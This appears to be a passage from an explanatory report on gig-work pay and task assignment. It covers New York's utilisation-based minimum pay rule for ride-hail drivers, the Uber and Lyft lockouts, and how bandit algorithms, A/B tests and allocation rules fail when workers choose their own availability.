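New York tried to solve the problem of unpaid waiting by building utilisation into the minimum pay for each trip. The Taxi and Limousine Commission, which regulates the city's taxis and ride apps, has set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers since February 2019. Its original formula was

minimum pay for a trip = (miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) ÷ utilisation

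Suppose the two rates come to $20 for an hour of driving with passengers. If drivers carry passengers half the time they are online, the company must pay $40 for that hour of trips, so a driver averages $20 for each hour online. If more drivers join and utilisation falls to 40%, the required pay rises to $50, and the average is still $20. As long as the formula uses current utilisation, extra drivers don't reduce hourly earnings, because the companies pay for the added idle time.

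The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission expected this cost to persuade Uber and Lyft to take on fewer new drivers. According to its *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), the companies instead kept adding drivers and restricted when existing ones could work. In 2019 and again in 2024, they used lockouts, refusing to let approved drivers log on, and sometimes logged drivers off in the middle of a shift.

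Locking idle drivers out of the app raises utilisation without adding trips. If 500 of 1,000 online drivers have passengers, utilisation is 50%. Locking out 57 of the idle drivers raises it to 53%.

That figure mattered because each January the commission used the previous year's utilisation across both companies to update the formula. If utilisation was at least 53%, the formula used 58% for the following year. Otherwise, it used the actual figure. A trip worth $20 before the adjustment had to pay $34.48 if utilisation was 53%, but $37.81, almost 10% more, if it was 52.9%. In the 12 months before the 2024 lockouts, utilisation was 53.3%, so a small increase in idle time could have made every trip considerably more expensive.

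### Three accounts of the lockouts

According to the regulator, the companies manipulated drivers' availability. They took on too many drivers, then made those drivers bear the cost by cutting their hours. One company's lockouts could also push the other to follow, because drivers shut out of one app would log on to the other.

Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, says in Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025) that the companies "used lockouts to game the rules". Desai also accused them of threatening lockouts to frighten drivers into opposing the pay standard. Some drivers reported losing nearly half their income.

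Uber and Lyft blamed the pay formula. An Uber spokesperson told Gothamist that the old rules had created "perverse incentives" and an unpredictable experience for drivers. In the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Public Hearing Comments* (2025), Uber argued that restricting its control over access to the app would make the industry less efficient. It also said companies would be unable to predict their costs if the commission stopped updating utilisation on a fixed schedule, as it planned to do. Lyft warned that higher pay would reduce demand, leave too many drivers for the remaining trips and might force it to remove some drivers. The commission replied that companies had made such predictions for almost seven years and that it had not seen enough evidence for them.

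All three accounts describe companies that cut drivers' access because the pay rule made idle drivers expensive. They differ on whether to blame a rule that charged for idle time or companies that kept signing up drivers they couldn't keep busy.

### The rules since August 2025

The commission changed the formula and restricted lockouts in rules that took effect on 1 August 2025. The formula now uses fixed utilisation figures of 53.3% for per-minute pay and 68.5% for per-mile pay. The mileage figure is higher because drivers drive less distance while they wait. A 30-minute, 7.5-mile trip pays at least $29.07, about 5% more than in 2024. The commission can change the utilisation figures only through public rule-making.

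Uber and Lyft must also give a driver 72 hours' notice before keeping her off the app on a given day. Once she logs on, they must let her keep accepting trips for at least 16 hours, and the 16 hours start again after an eight-hour break. The commission chose 16 hours because many drivers work the morning and evening rush hours with a long gap between them. Each violation carries a $500 fine.

Lockouts with notice remain legal. The companies can also bar a driver without notice for breaking their rules, including by cancelling or declining too many trips, even poor ones.

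The fixed figures remove most of the incentive for lockouts, because shutting out idle drivers no longer lowers the minimum pay. But they also remove the automatic protection against oversupply. If actual utilisation drops to 48%, the minimum for each trip stays the same, so average earnings for an hour online at that minimum fall by about 10%. Until the commission updates the figures, New York's drivers face much the same problem as Seattle's couriers.

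New York, unlike Seattle, also limits entry by capping licences for ride-hailing vehicles. Electric cars were exempt for a time, but in the year to January 2026 almost all new licences went to wheelchair-accessible vehicles, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). The review counted 103,618 licensed vehicles, 14% fewer than in August 2019. The cap makes it harder for an influx of new drivers to cancel out a rise in pay, but drivers can still work longer hours or rent a licensed car. Uber argues that the cap has pushed more of them into expensive rentals.

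Drivers may also keep part of a pay increase if entry is limited and trips fall by less than pay rises. An and colleagues cite a study by Koustas, Parrott and Reich of New York's 2019 pay standard, which found that a 1% rise in fares reduced trips by about 0.7%.

In early figures under the new rules, drivers' median gross weekly earnings ranged from about $1,100 to $1,400 between February 2025 and January 2026, in line with previous years apart from a small recent increase. Trips on Uber and Lyft rose by 4.9% in the year to December 2025, and the average rider waited 5.4 minutes in January 2026, up from 4.8 a year earlier. In March 2026, the commission raised the rates by a further 3.36% for inflation. The review doesn't report utilisation, hours worked or how many drivers the companies locked out, and weekly earnings can rise because drivers work longer.

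The lockout rules don't protect drivers whose accounts the companies close permanently. New York passed a separate law that bars the companies from removing drivers without formal notice or an investigation. Reuters' *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026) reports that both companies went to court, arguing that the law would force them to keep dangerous drivers. A federal court blocked the law, and Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that unions and workers' groups have asked an appeals court to reinstate it.

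## What goes wrong when an algorithm treats workers as passive arms?

A pay rule like New York's sets the minimum a trip can pay, but the platform's assignment rule still decides who gets it. Platforms usually want to give each task to the worker most likely to do it well, but they can find out how good someone is only by giving them tasks. Bandit algorithms, a standard method for this problem, repeatedly pick one of several options, called arms, and learn from the results. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to choose between playing the one that has paid best so far and trying the others.

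Most bandit algorithms cannot represent the possibility that a courier who gets too few orders will find other work. They treat each worker like a slot machine, which stays available however rarely anyone plays it.

### How a bandit algorithm learns whom to pick

Suppose a platform has two workers. A does 90% of her tasks well and B does 70% of his well, but the platform doesn't know this at the start. If it sent 1,000 tasks to A, it would expect 900 successes. Researchers judge a bandit algorithm by its regret:

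regret = expected successes from always picking the best arm − expected successes from the algorithm

If the algorithm sends 100 of the 1,000 tasks to B while it is learning, it expects 880 successes, so its regret is 20.

Always picking the worker with the best record so far can go badly wrong. If A fails her first task and B succeeds at his, A's record is 0% and she never gets another chance. The platform then loses about 200 successes in every 1,000 tasks. Upper confidence bound algorithms, or UCB, avoid this by adding a bonus for workers they know little about. In one common version,

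score = share of tasks done well + √(3 ln *t* / 2*n*)

where *t* is the number of tasks sent out so far and *n* is the number this worker has had. The worker with the highest score gets the next task. After 1,000 tasks, of which A has had 900, her score is 0.90 + 0.11 = 1.01. B's score is 0.70 + 0.32 = 1.02, so the algorithm gives him the next task in case his record was bad luck. After about ten more tasks his bonus has shrunk enough for A to move ahead again. In the long run, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, and the loss per task approaches zero.

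### Four assumptions about availability

This guarantee depends on A being able to take every task. If she is online only 70% of the time, the platform cannot achieve the promised 90 successes per 100 tasks, and it needs a model of who is available and why.

**Available at random.** In a sleeping bandit, as *One Arrow, Two Kills* (2022) defines it, some arms are unavailable in each round, and the algorithm is given the set of available arms before it chooses from them. With our two workers, the best plan is to send A every task she can take and B the rest, which gives 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.84 successes per task.

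Researchers have modeled the absence of arms in several ways. *Improved Sleeping Bandits with Stochastic Actions Sets and Adversarial Rewards* (2020) begins with arms that become available and unavailable independently of one another. In *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, Nguyen and Mehta (2024) let an imaginary opponent choose both the available arms and their results in every round.

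Bandit models that let an adversary remove any arm at any moment still don't account for workers who withhold their availability, because they measure regret against alternatives that face the same sequence of available arms. If a different rule would have kept more workers online, the regret calculation doesn't include that loss.

Nguyen and Mehta also proved that for any algorithm with the best possible worst-case guarantee, there can be an arm on which the loss is small compared with the total number of rounds but large compared with the rounds in which that arm was available. A platform could therefore have excellent overall results and still keep passing over a good worker who logs on only occasionally.

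Assigning a worker a task can affect when that worker is next available. *Blocking Bandits* (Basu, Sen and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where picking an arm makes it unavailable for a fixed number of rounds. In an example adapted from the paper, two workers always succeed but must sit out three rounds after each task, and a third succeeds half the time and must sit out one. If the platform always picks the best worker available, it uses the two reliable workers first, then the third, and has nobody for the fourth round. That yields 2.5 successes every four rounds. If it instead uses the third worker after each reliable one, it gets 3.

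Basu and colleagues proved that always picking the best available arm earns at least about 63% of the maximum in the long run. They also point out that sleeping-bandit results don't carry over, because once past choices affect who is available, two algorithms no longer choose from the same set of arms.

Restless bandits go further and let every arm's condition change even when it isn't picked, so a tired courier can recover while others work. Lee, Chao and Duenyas (2026), in *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization*, reverse the blocking idea for a firm that keeps a team of fixed size. People on the team stay available, while people outside it may be busy for a random time, which delays hiring. Availability depends on the firm's earlier decisions and on chance, but the workers still don't choose it.

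Workers can time their arrival in response to an algorithm's pricing rule. *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* (Slivkins and Vaughan, 2013) lists this "strategic timing" among the field's open problems. Its example is a client whose algorithm starts with a low price for a type of task and gradually raises it. Workers who understand this will arrive later. If the price starts at $1 and rises to $2, a worker who waits doubles her pay. The algorithm records only that nobody accepted at $1, so it can't distinguish workers who are waiting from workers whose minimum is above $1.

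Slivkins and Vaughan explain that research on task assignment ignores such behaviour to keep the mathematics manageable. Nine years later, in *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), Wang, Li and colleagues found that most such research still assumed the platform knows everything about its workers and tasks in advance.

### When the second-best worker leaves

Suppose a task arrives every 15 minutes and pays $10. B can earn $16 an hour elsewhere, so he stays only if he averages at least $4 per task that arrives. A is online 70% of the time, as before.

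A sleeping bandit algorithm learns to send worker A every task she can take. Worker B gets the other 30%, earns $12 an hour, and leaves. If the platform instead gives him 40% of all tasks, he earns exactly $16 an hour and stays.

| Per 100 tasks | Done by A | Done by B | Not done | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending A everything she can take, as predicted | 70 | 30 | 0 | 84 |
| The same rule after B leaves | 70 | 0 | 30 | 63 |
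| Giving B 40% | 60 | 40 | 0 | 82 |

The platform gives up two successes to keep B, which avoids losing 21. If it chose the other rule, it might not notice the mistake, because two common measures look good after B leaves. The success rate on completed tasks rises from 84% to 90%, since A does all of them. The algorithm's regret, as defined for sleeping bandits, is zero, because A was the best worker online every time it picked her. The problem shows up only in the 30 tasks that nobody did.

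The platform would do better to let B go if A were online more than about 91% of the time, because she would then deliver over 82 successes alone. The calculation also assumes that A stays online as much when she gets fewer tasks. She now gets 60 instead of 70, so her average falls from $28 an hour to $24. If she responds by logging on less, 82 is an overestimate.

The closest published model, in *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (Ben-Porat and Torkan, 2023), concerns creators such as bloggers rather than gig workers. A website shows each visitor one creator's work, and any creator who gets too few views in a period leaves for good. In one example, half the visitors like only the first creator and half like only the second. To stay, the first creator needs 10 views in every 100 visits and the second needs 60. If the site shows everyone what they like, the second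 creator gets about 50 views and soon leaves, after which only half the visitors are satisfied. If the site also shows the second creator to about a fifth of the first one's fans, both stay and about 90% of visitors are satisfied.

The same subsidy backfires when only a tenth of visitors like the second creator, because keeping both creators satisfies about half the visitors, while letting the second one go satisfies 90%. Ben-Porat and Torkan proved that never subsidising anyone and always keeping everyone each lead, in some markets, to losses that grow in proportion to the number of visits. An algorithm has to learn which creators to keep before they leave, since those who leave don't return.

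The algorithm in this model is given the number of views each creator needs. Ben-Porat and Torkan note that losses of this size are unavoidable if creators keep that number private. Gig platforms mostly lack the equivalent number for their workers. B's minimum is his reservation wage, which changes from hour to hour, and he would gain by exaggerating it.

Departures can also spread. In *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024), users leave as well when recommendations suit them poorly. The paper cites research on the streaming site Twitch, where both viewing and production fell in a star's categories after the star left, including among smaller creators of similar content. In the two-worker example, the customers whose 30 tasks went undone may not come back, which would shrink A's work too.

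### Does FORGE simulate strategic workers?

Banerjee's simulator of 100 contractors, FORGE, is an attempt to put workers' own decisions into a bandit problem. Each contractor has a fatigue level between 0 and 1, which the simulator updates after every task:

- for the contractor who got the task: new fatigue = old fatigue + declared availability × load, up to 1
- for everyone else: new fatigue = old fatigue − recovery, down to 0

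Contractors declare an availability of 1 for a full load and 0.5 for a half load. They switch to half loads at 75% of the burnout level, above which they mostly fail.

Suppose the burnout level is 0.8, a full load adds 0.2 and a half load adds 0.1. A contractor who starts at 0.5 and always takes full loads goes to 0.7 and then 0.9, so she burns out on the second task. If she switches to half loads above 0.6, she goes to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and burns out on the third. Switching gives her one more good task, but she recovers only if the platform lets her rest.

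Banerjee also proposes an algorithm to assign the tasks. It considers contractors with the right specialty and gives each a score with three parts:

- A neural network's prediction that the contractor will succeed, based on the task and the contractor's specialty, fatigue, price and declared availability.
- A UCB bonus for uncertainty.
- A score from TOPSIS, a fixed formula that weighs how well a contractor matches the task, reputation and cost. This part counts for less as time goes on.

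Banerjee first trains the network on simulated data. The main experiment ran for 200 tasks, and its results were averaged over five runs. The table compares the algorithm with two simple rules, TOPSIS alone, and two standard bandits, LinUCB and Thompson sampling. LinUCB predicts success with a linear formula and adds a bonus for uncertainty, while Thompson sampling chooses using random draws from its current probability estimates.

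| Method | Average chance of success, tasks 150–200 | Contractors used, out of 100 | Tasks sent to burned-out contractors | Share of tasks sent to contractors on half load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee's algorithm | 0.555 | 7.6 | 25.8 | 37.4% |
| TOPSIS alone | 0.538 | 5.8 | 28.8 | 38.4% |
| Highest reputation | 0.441 | 11.8 | 22.8 | 36.2% |
| Lowest price | 0.463 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 8.9% |
| LinUCB | 0.518 | 99.6 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
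| Thompson sampling | 0.449 | 96.6 | 0 | 0% |

Banerjee's algorithm has the highest success rate of the six, though its lead over TOPSIS is well within the variation between runs. Banerjee also claims that the algorithm learns to treat a half-load declaration as an early sign of burnout and to send work elsewhere. The last column doesn't support this. The algorithm picked contractors who were protecting themselves in 37.4% of rounds, against 38.4% for TOPSIS, which ignores the declarations. Picking by reputation alone did slightly better than both.

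Two features of the design may explain why. Banerjee set fatigue to zero in all the training data, so the network had only the 200 live tasks to learn that tired contractors fail. The weight on TOPSIS also shrinks by only 0.05% per task, so it was still at about 90% of its starting value when the experiment ended.

The algorithm seems to respond to fatigue when the penalty for ignoring it is large. When Banerjee made fatigue build up twice as fast, the algorithm sent about 84 tasks to burned-out contractors, compared with 97 for TOPSIS. A version without the advance training sent only 76. But this doesn't show that the declarations helped, because the algorithm already receives each contractor's fatigue as an input, and a declaration shows only whether that fatigue is above a certain level. Fixing every declaration at full load would test whether they add anything. Banerjee points out that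 the design allows this comparison but doesn't report one.

The contractors aren't strategic in the sense used here either, because they all follow the same 75% rule whichever algorithm assigns the work. They respond to their own fatigue, not to the algorithm. A contractor on half load still accepts every task and does it equally well, so holding back never leaves a task undone. FORGE is therefore a restless bandit in which tired arms wear out more slowly.

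Banerjee's contractors also cannot leave for lack of work. The algorithm gave all 200 tasks to about eight people, and the other 92 or so earned nothing but stayed. Most would have left if they had needed a minimum income, as B does. Banerjee did test turnover by replacing up to half the contractors at random, and the algorithm's regret fell from about 56 to 48 because the replacements arrived rested. Losing workers doesn't hurt the platform in a market where each one is replaced immediately.

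That also affects how to read the LinUCB result, which came within 0.04 of the best success rate with almost no burnout by spreading tasks over nearly everyone. Banerjee rejects this approach because keeping 100 contractors engaged is expensive, but the success rates in the table don't account for that expense or for the loss of contractors who get no work.

Banerjee cites three works for the claim that real contractors make strategic availability decisions to protect their long-run earnings. Judging by their titles, one evaluates software agents that coordinate mobile crowdsourcing, one is about forming teams of crowdworkers, and one reviews the mathematics of restless bandits. None of the titles suggests a measurement of workers withholding availability. The driver and courier studies are better evidence that workers do this, but they don't show workers behaving as FORGE's contractors do.

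### Faking results and staying away

Another group of studies gives arms motives of their own, but lets them manipulate their results rather than their availability.

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models arms that produce some value each time the platform picks them and choose how much of it to pass on. Suppose the arms are two contractors whose work is worth $1 and $0.80 a task, and the platform uses EXP3, an algorithm that picks an arm more often the better its past results. If the contractors compete, the better one passes on slightly more than $0.80, gets nearly all the work and keeps about $0.20 a task. If neither passes on anything, their results are identical, so the algorithm splits the work evenly. Averaged over all tasks, the better one then earns $0.50 a task and the other $0.40, while the platform gets nothing.

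Braverman and colleagues proved that a version of this problem affects every algorithm that guarantees low regret against an opponent. For each one, there is some market in which the arms have an approximate Nash equilibrium that leaves the platform with almost nothing per task. The arms don't need to communicate, because each can watch how the platform divides the work and start competing if the division becomes uneven. The algorithm can't rule out this equilibrium, but the result doesn't show that arms will reach it.

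Standard bandits perform much better when arms can fake only a limited number of good results. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, considered arms that want to be picked as often as possible and can inflate their results within a budget. Suppose A succeeds on 90% of tasks and B on 70%, but B can fake 30 successes. B's reported average can then match A's for 150 tasks, since 30/150 covers the 20-point gap. Giving those tasks to B instead of A loses the platform 150 × 0.2 = 30 successes, the same as B's budget.

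Feng, Parkes and Xu proved that the damage grows roughly in proportion to the total budget for UCB, Thompson sampling and a third common algorithm. If the budget is small compared with the number of tasks, the best arm still gets nearly all the tasks. An arm's best strategy against UCB is to spend its whole budget the first time the platform picks it.

*Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended this to platforms that pick several workers at once. Its main example is a data-labelling service whose workers might misrepresent their results to get more tasks. The algorithm adds an extra bonus based on the largest budget any worker could have, and the bonus shrinks as a worker does more tasks.

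These guarantees don't cover workers who withhold their availability, for three reasons:

- **The data are honest.** An algorithm can guard against false results by allowing for some inflation. When B logs off, every result on record is true, and the missing tasks never enter the calculation.
- **The loss has no limit.** B's 30 fake successes cost the platform about 30 successes in total. His departure costs 19 per 100 tasks, compared with the rule that keeps him, for as long as he stays away.
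- **The best workers matter most.** Feng, Parkes and Xu could assume that the best arm never manipulates, because inflating its results would only help the platform pick it. But when the best worker stays offline, the platform loses its most valuable arm.

Withholding can also cost the worker very little, as in the simulated airport lot.

### Why past records mislead

A platform that wants to test a new assignment rule can first replay its records. For each past task, it checks who was online and estimates how the new rule's choice would have turned out.

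Suppose the platform's records cover 1,000 tasks, of which B received 40%. B was online for all of them and A for 700. A succeeds on 90% of tasks and B on 70%, so the platform got 820 successes. Replaying the records under a rule that gives A every task that arrives while A is online predicts 700 × 0.90 + 300 × 0.70 = 840 successes. But once the platform adopts that rule, B's share falls to 30% and he leaves, so it gets only 630. The replay assumed B would stay online, but he had stayed because the old rule paid him enough.

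Statisticians can correct such records for the old rule's bias by giving more weight to assignments it rarely made. This improves the estimate of how well each worker does, but it can't show who would have been online under a different rule, because the records contain no days on which B earned $12 an hour.

### Why A/B tests mislead

The usual answer to unreliable records is an A/B test, which applies the new rule to a random group and compares the results with everyone else's. The test works when treating one group doesn't affect the other, but in a labour market it often does, because both groups draw on the same workers and tasks.

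Suppose the platform tries the rule that favours A on a random 10% of tasks and keeps giving B 40% of the rest. B now gets 39% of all tasks, so his pay slips from $16.00 to $15.60 an hour. Two things could happen:

- He doesn't notice the 40 cents, and stays. The new rule gets 84 successes per 100 tasks and the old one gets 82. The platform adopts the new rule everywhere, B's pay drops to $12 and he leaves.
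- He leaves over the 40 cents. Both groups of tasks then get 63 successes per 100, and the test finds no difference between the rules.

In neither case does the test detect the loss. A larger test makes the first outcome less likely, but the second more so.

*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) analyzes a similar problem with tests of higher pay. Suppose a ride platform raises pay for a small random group of drivers. More of them come online, and the platform concludes that a raise for everyone would attract drivers at the same rate. But that raise would also spread the same riders over more drivers, as Uber's fare increases did, so it would attract a smaller share of drivers than the test suggested. Testing on half the drivers distorts the result further, because one group can take trips from the other, as may have happened at Lyft.

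In Wager and Xu's model, workers decide each day whether to be active by comparing what they expect to earn with what they could get elsewhere, and the platform divides tasks at random among those who are active. Their main formula can be written in percentages:

response when everyone gets the raise = *E* / (1 + *E* × *M*)

*E* is the percentage by which the number of active workers rises when pay goes up by 1% and the number of tasks per worker stays the same. A small A/B test measures *E*. *M* is the percentage by which tasks per worker fall when 1% more workers are active. It is close to 0 when there are far more tasks than workers can handle, and close to 1 when there are far too many workers.

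If *E* is 1.5, a 10% raise has these approximate effects:

| Market | *M* | Extra workers predicted by a small A/B test | Extra workers when everyone gets the raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far more tasks than workers can handle | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| In between | 0.5 | 15% | 8.6% |
| Heavy oversupply | 1 | 15% | 6% |

In the last row, 6% more workers are active, so each gets about 6% fewer tasks, and a 10% raise increases expected earnings by only about 4%. Workers respond to that 4%, and 1.5 × 4% gives the 6% increase in active workers. A platform that relied on its test would expect 2.5 times as many additional active workers as it gets.

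### How to test pay without misleading results

A platform can avoid the problem by changing pay for everyone and comparing days. But Wager and Xu point out that a change from rain one day to sun the next can affect profits more than any modest change in pay. The platform would need large, expensive pay changes to see an effect.

It could also randomise by city or country, provided few workers or customers cross between them. But then the number of places limits what it can learn. A company with 200 million customers in 100 countries would have a sample of 100 if it randomised by country.

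Wager and Xu propose a third approach. Each day, the platform randomly raises or lowers each worker's pay by a small amount. Because the increases and cuts balance, the total number of active workers and the number of tasks each one gets barely change. The platform compares the two groups to estimate *E* and uses the formula to work out what would happen if everyone's pay changed. It then adjusts the standard rate slightly in the more profitable direction and repeats the process the next day.

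In their simulation, pay started at 30 per task and quickly settled at about 17, close to the most profitable level. For comparison, they simulated a platform that set one random rate between 10 and 30 for everyone each day. It also estimated the best rate reasonably well, but it lost much more money along the way because it paid far too much or too little on many days.

Standard bandit theory doesn't cover this design, even when it allows an algorithm to pick many arms at once, because it assumes each worker's result is independent of what the others receive on the same day. Here each result does depend on what the others receive, and Wager and Xu's correction accounts for that.

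Their method works only if the platform already knows *M*, how tasks per worker change as more people come online, and if workers decide separately, each ignoring her own effect on the market. It would therefore misjudge a parking lot of drivers who log off together. It also divides tasks at random and treats each day separately. So it is useful for setting pay, but it couldn't have predicted that B would leave for good because the assignment rule favors someone else.

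## Which allocation rules keep workers available?

A platform that loses good workers by giving them too few tasks can change its assignment rule to give them a reason to stay. Economists write this as a participation constraint, which requires a worker to expect at least as much from the platform as she could get elsewhere. The platform's problem is then to

maximise the number of tasks done well, while expected hourly earnings ≥ reservation wage for each worker it needs

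Ekbatani and Caldentey (2026), in *A Stochastic Growth Model for Online Platforms*, distinguish a participation constraint that must hold only when a worker joins from one that must also hold at every later moment. Gig workers can quit on any day, so an allocation rule has to meet the stricter constraint. Randomised dispatch and price floors give workers less reason to refuse trips or log off together, but neither guarantees any worker enough to make staying worthwhile.

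The platform can meet the constraint with more tasks or with more pay per task. In the two-worker example, B needs $16 an hour and stays if he gets 40% of the tasks at $10 each. He would also stay for 30% of the tasks at $13.33 each. That would recover the two successes per 100 tasks that the platform gave up to keep him, but it would cost an extra $100 per 100 tasks, or $50 for each recovered success.

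### Why workers may hide what they need

The platform doesn't know B's reservation wage, and he has good reason to exaggerate it. The platform would get 70 successes per 100 tasks if it gave him every task, but only 63 without him. If B claimed to need $40 an hour and the platform believed him, it would do better to give him all the work than to lose him.

Asking workers which tasks they prefer causes a similar problem. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026) concerns child-welfare caseworkers, whose employers often give the next case to whoever has waited longest for one. It proposes a market in which caseworkers get budgets of play money and state their preferences, and the software adjusts the budgets to keep workloads equal. The paper proves that no method can always achieve all of the following:

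- no reassignment of the cases would help one worker without hurting another
- workloads even out in the long run
- no worker gains by misreporting

Caseworkers can gain by lying in the proposed market. A gig platform may not need equal workloads, so the proof may not apply to it directly.

A platform can also watch what workers do instead of asking them, as Nouli and colleagues did with their pay algorithm. But their model of workers' choices covers only current offers, so it would lead to the wrong conclusion about a worker who refuses a fair offer today to raise tomorrow's offer.

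*Unintended Consequences of Advances in Matching Technologies* models workers who learn from the jobs they receive and use what they learn to decide whether to take part. In this model, better matching software can therefore lower a platform's revenue.

### Guaranteeing a minimum share of tasks

The most direct fix is to guarantee each worker a minimum share of the tasks. *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints* (Li, Liu and Ji, 2019) adds this guarantee to a sleeping bandit that can pick several workers in each round, requiring it to pick each worker in at least a set fraction of rounds over the long run.

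Their algorithm keeps a running tally of the tasks it owes each worker. B's tally grows by 0.4 with every task that arrives and falls by 1 whenever he gets one. Each available worker then has a score:

score = tasks owed + *η* × estimated chance of success

The estimate includes a UCB bonus for uncertainty, and the designer chooses the weight *η*. A succeeds on 90% of tasks and B on 70%, so once the algorithm has learned these rates, A's score starts 0.2 × *η* ahead. B takes tasks from her only when his tally of owed tasks is large enough to close that gap. He already gets the 30% of tasks that arrive while she is offline, so his tally grows by only about 0.1 per task.

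| Weight on success (*η*) | Tasks owed to B before he takes any from A | Time to reach that point | Most the guarantee can cost in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 5 hours | 10 successes per 100 tasks |
| 100 | 20 | 50 hours | 1 success per 100 tasks |

Until the tally reaches that point, B earns $12 an hour. He might wait five hours for his full share, but he would probably leave before fifty. He would also never get the 20 tasks back, because the tally stays near 20 from then on. The guarantee still holds mathematically, since 20 tasks are negligible in his share of many thousands. Li, Liu and Ji found the same trade-off in simulations, where settings that lost less reward took longer to meet the guarantee.

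They proved that the algorithm can meet essentially any set of minimum shares that some rule could meet, but the proof assumes that availability is random. If B can choose when to log on, he has a reason to stay away, because his tally keeps growing while he is offline. Suppose *η* is 10 and he logs off for 50 tasks, or twelve and a half hours. He is then due 20 more tasks, and when he returns the algorithm sends him about 33 in a row. He does as many tasks as if he had been online throughout, but in 40% of the time, so he earns $40 an hour instead of $16. While he is away, about 15 tasks go undone because A is offline too. Counting only the tasks that arrive while B is online would remove this incentive.

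Li, Liu and Ji's leading example is devices sharing a wireless channel, and they didn't test the algorithm on workers.

Garud Iyengar and Raghav Singal offer a guarantee closer to what B needs. As Ekbatani and Caldentey describe it, each worker must be able to expect at least a certain number of future jobs at any moment. This suits a worker who is thinking of leaving, because he cares about future jobs rather than his past average. Iyengar and Singal's algorithm, Tracker, is a compromise between two simpler rules. One always picks the best worker available, which gives B 30% of the tasks and drives him away. The other picks whoever has had the fewest jobs, which gives him half and yields 80 successes per 100 tasks. The best split gives him 40%. Singal lists the paper, *Online Allocation with Heterogeneous Supply and Minimum Workload Guarantees*, as forthcoming in *Operations Research*.

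Promising a worker a share of the tasks also does not guarantee his income. If tasks arrived every 20 minutes instead of every 15, B would earn $12 an hour from his 40% share, and he would leave even though the platform had kept its promise.

### Letting workers ask for time slots

A worker may care more about when she gets tasks than how many she gets. *Workforce Scheduling with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Besbes, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that allocates time slots to workers who choose strategically when to work. Each worker weighs her preferred hours against the slots she gets and the total time she has to make available.

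The researchers found serious limitations in several types of policy that platforms now use, because the policies either don't let workers fully express their preferences or ignore differences between workers. Amazon Flex gives most delivery blocks to whoever claims them first, and this rule seems to have the same weakness. It rewards speed and doesn't show which drivers would stop driving without a second block.

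Suppose a platform needs one courier at lunch and two at dinner, and each slot pays $60. One courier wants both slots and could earn $110 a day elsewhere. Two others want only dinner. If the platform draws lots for dinner, the first courier expects $60 from lunch and two thirds of $60 from dinner, or $100 in total. She leaves, and nobody works lunch. If she has priority for dinner, she earns $120 and stays, so the platform fills all three slots.

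In *Workforce Scheduling with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that lets workers state their preferred times and puts full-timers ahead of part-timers. They prove guarantees for both the number of workers available and effective wages, meaning pay after allowing for time spent idle. Their numerical experiments, based on New York City data, suggest that such a policy can raise wages without reducing the supply of workers. No platform tested the policy on real drivers.

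Giving full-timers priority may reduce part-timers' earnings. The two dinner couriers in the example now share one slot, so each works every other evening and averages $30 a day. Without the rule, the full-timer would have left and each of them would then have earned $60 a day. Part-timers also have a reason to claim to be full-timers, as almost all freelancers on one marketplace did when they could state their capacity for free. The platform could base priority on hours worked, but then a full-timer who fell ill would lose priority.

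Slots also limit workers' freedom. Uber drivers' hours vary so much from week to week that many would find it hard to commit to slots in advance.

### Rewarding workers who joined early

New platforms have too few customers to keep their first workers busy, and often pay them subsidies until demand grows. Ekbatani and Caldentey studied whether a platform could promise those workers a larger share of later work instead.

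In the paper's model, workers arrive one at a time, the number of orders grows as more of them join, and every worker could earn the same amount elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, restated in hourly terms, customers pay $16 an order, the platform keeps $2, and each courier could earn $16 an hour in another job.

| Couriers on the platform | Orders per hour | First courier's hourly earnings | Second courier's hourly earnings | Third courier's hourly earnings |
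|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $14 | | |
| 2 | 2 | $16 | $12 | |
| 3 | 4 | $20 | $20 | $16 |

In this example, a courier's expected pay is half her pay in the present stage plus half her expected pay afterwards. The first courier therefore expects ½ × $14 + ¼ × $16 + ¼ × $20 = $16 an hour, which is what she could earn elsewhere. The second starts at $12 and expects ½ × $12 + ½ × $20 = $16. Both accept low pay at first because they will have priority for orders later.

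If the three couriers split the work equally, each would earn $14 an hour in the first two stages and $18.67 in the last. The first courier would expect only about $15.17, so she wouldn't join, and the platform would never start. The third would get $18.67 from her first day, $2.67 more than it takes to attract her.

Ekbatani and Caldentey proved that a platform using seniority in this way gains nothing from unlimited outside funding, provided that workers and the platform are equally patient. They also proved that promising workers enough to keep them from ever quitting costs the platform no more than promising them enough to join. In a numerical example with a larger market, they compared the best seniority rule with simpler ones:

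| Rule | Number of workers at full size | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Priority by seniority, flexible fee | 58 | 1.00 |
| Priority by seniority, fixed fee | 58 | 0.94 |
| Equal shares, flexible fee | 58 | 0.92 |
| Equal shares, fixed fee | 60 | 0.79 |

These results are proofs and calculations that assume every worker has the same reservation wage, the platform knows it, and workers know the demand and can check how the platform assigns orders.

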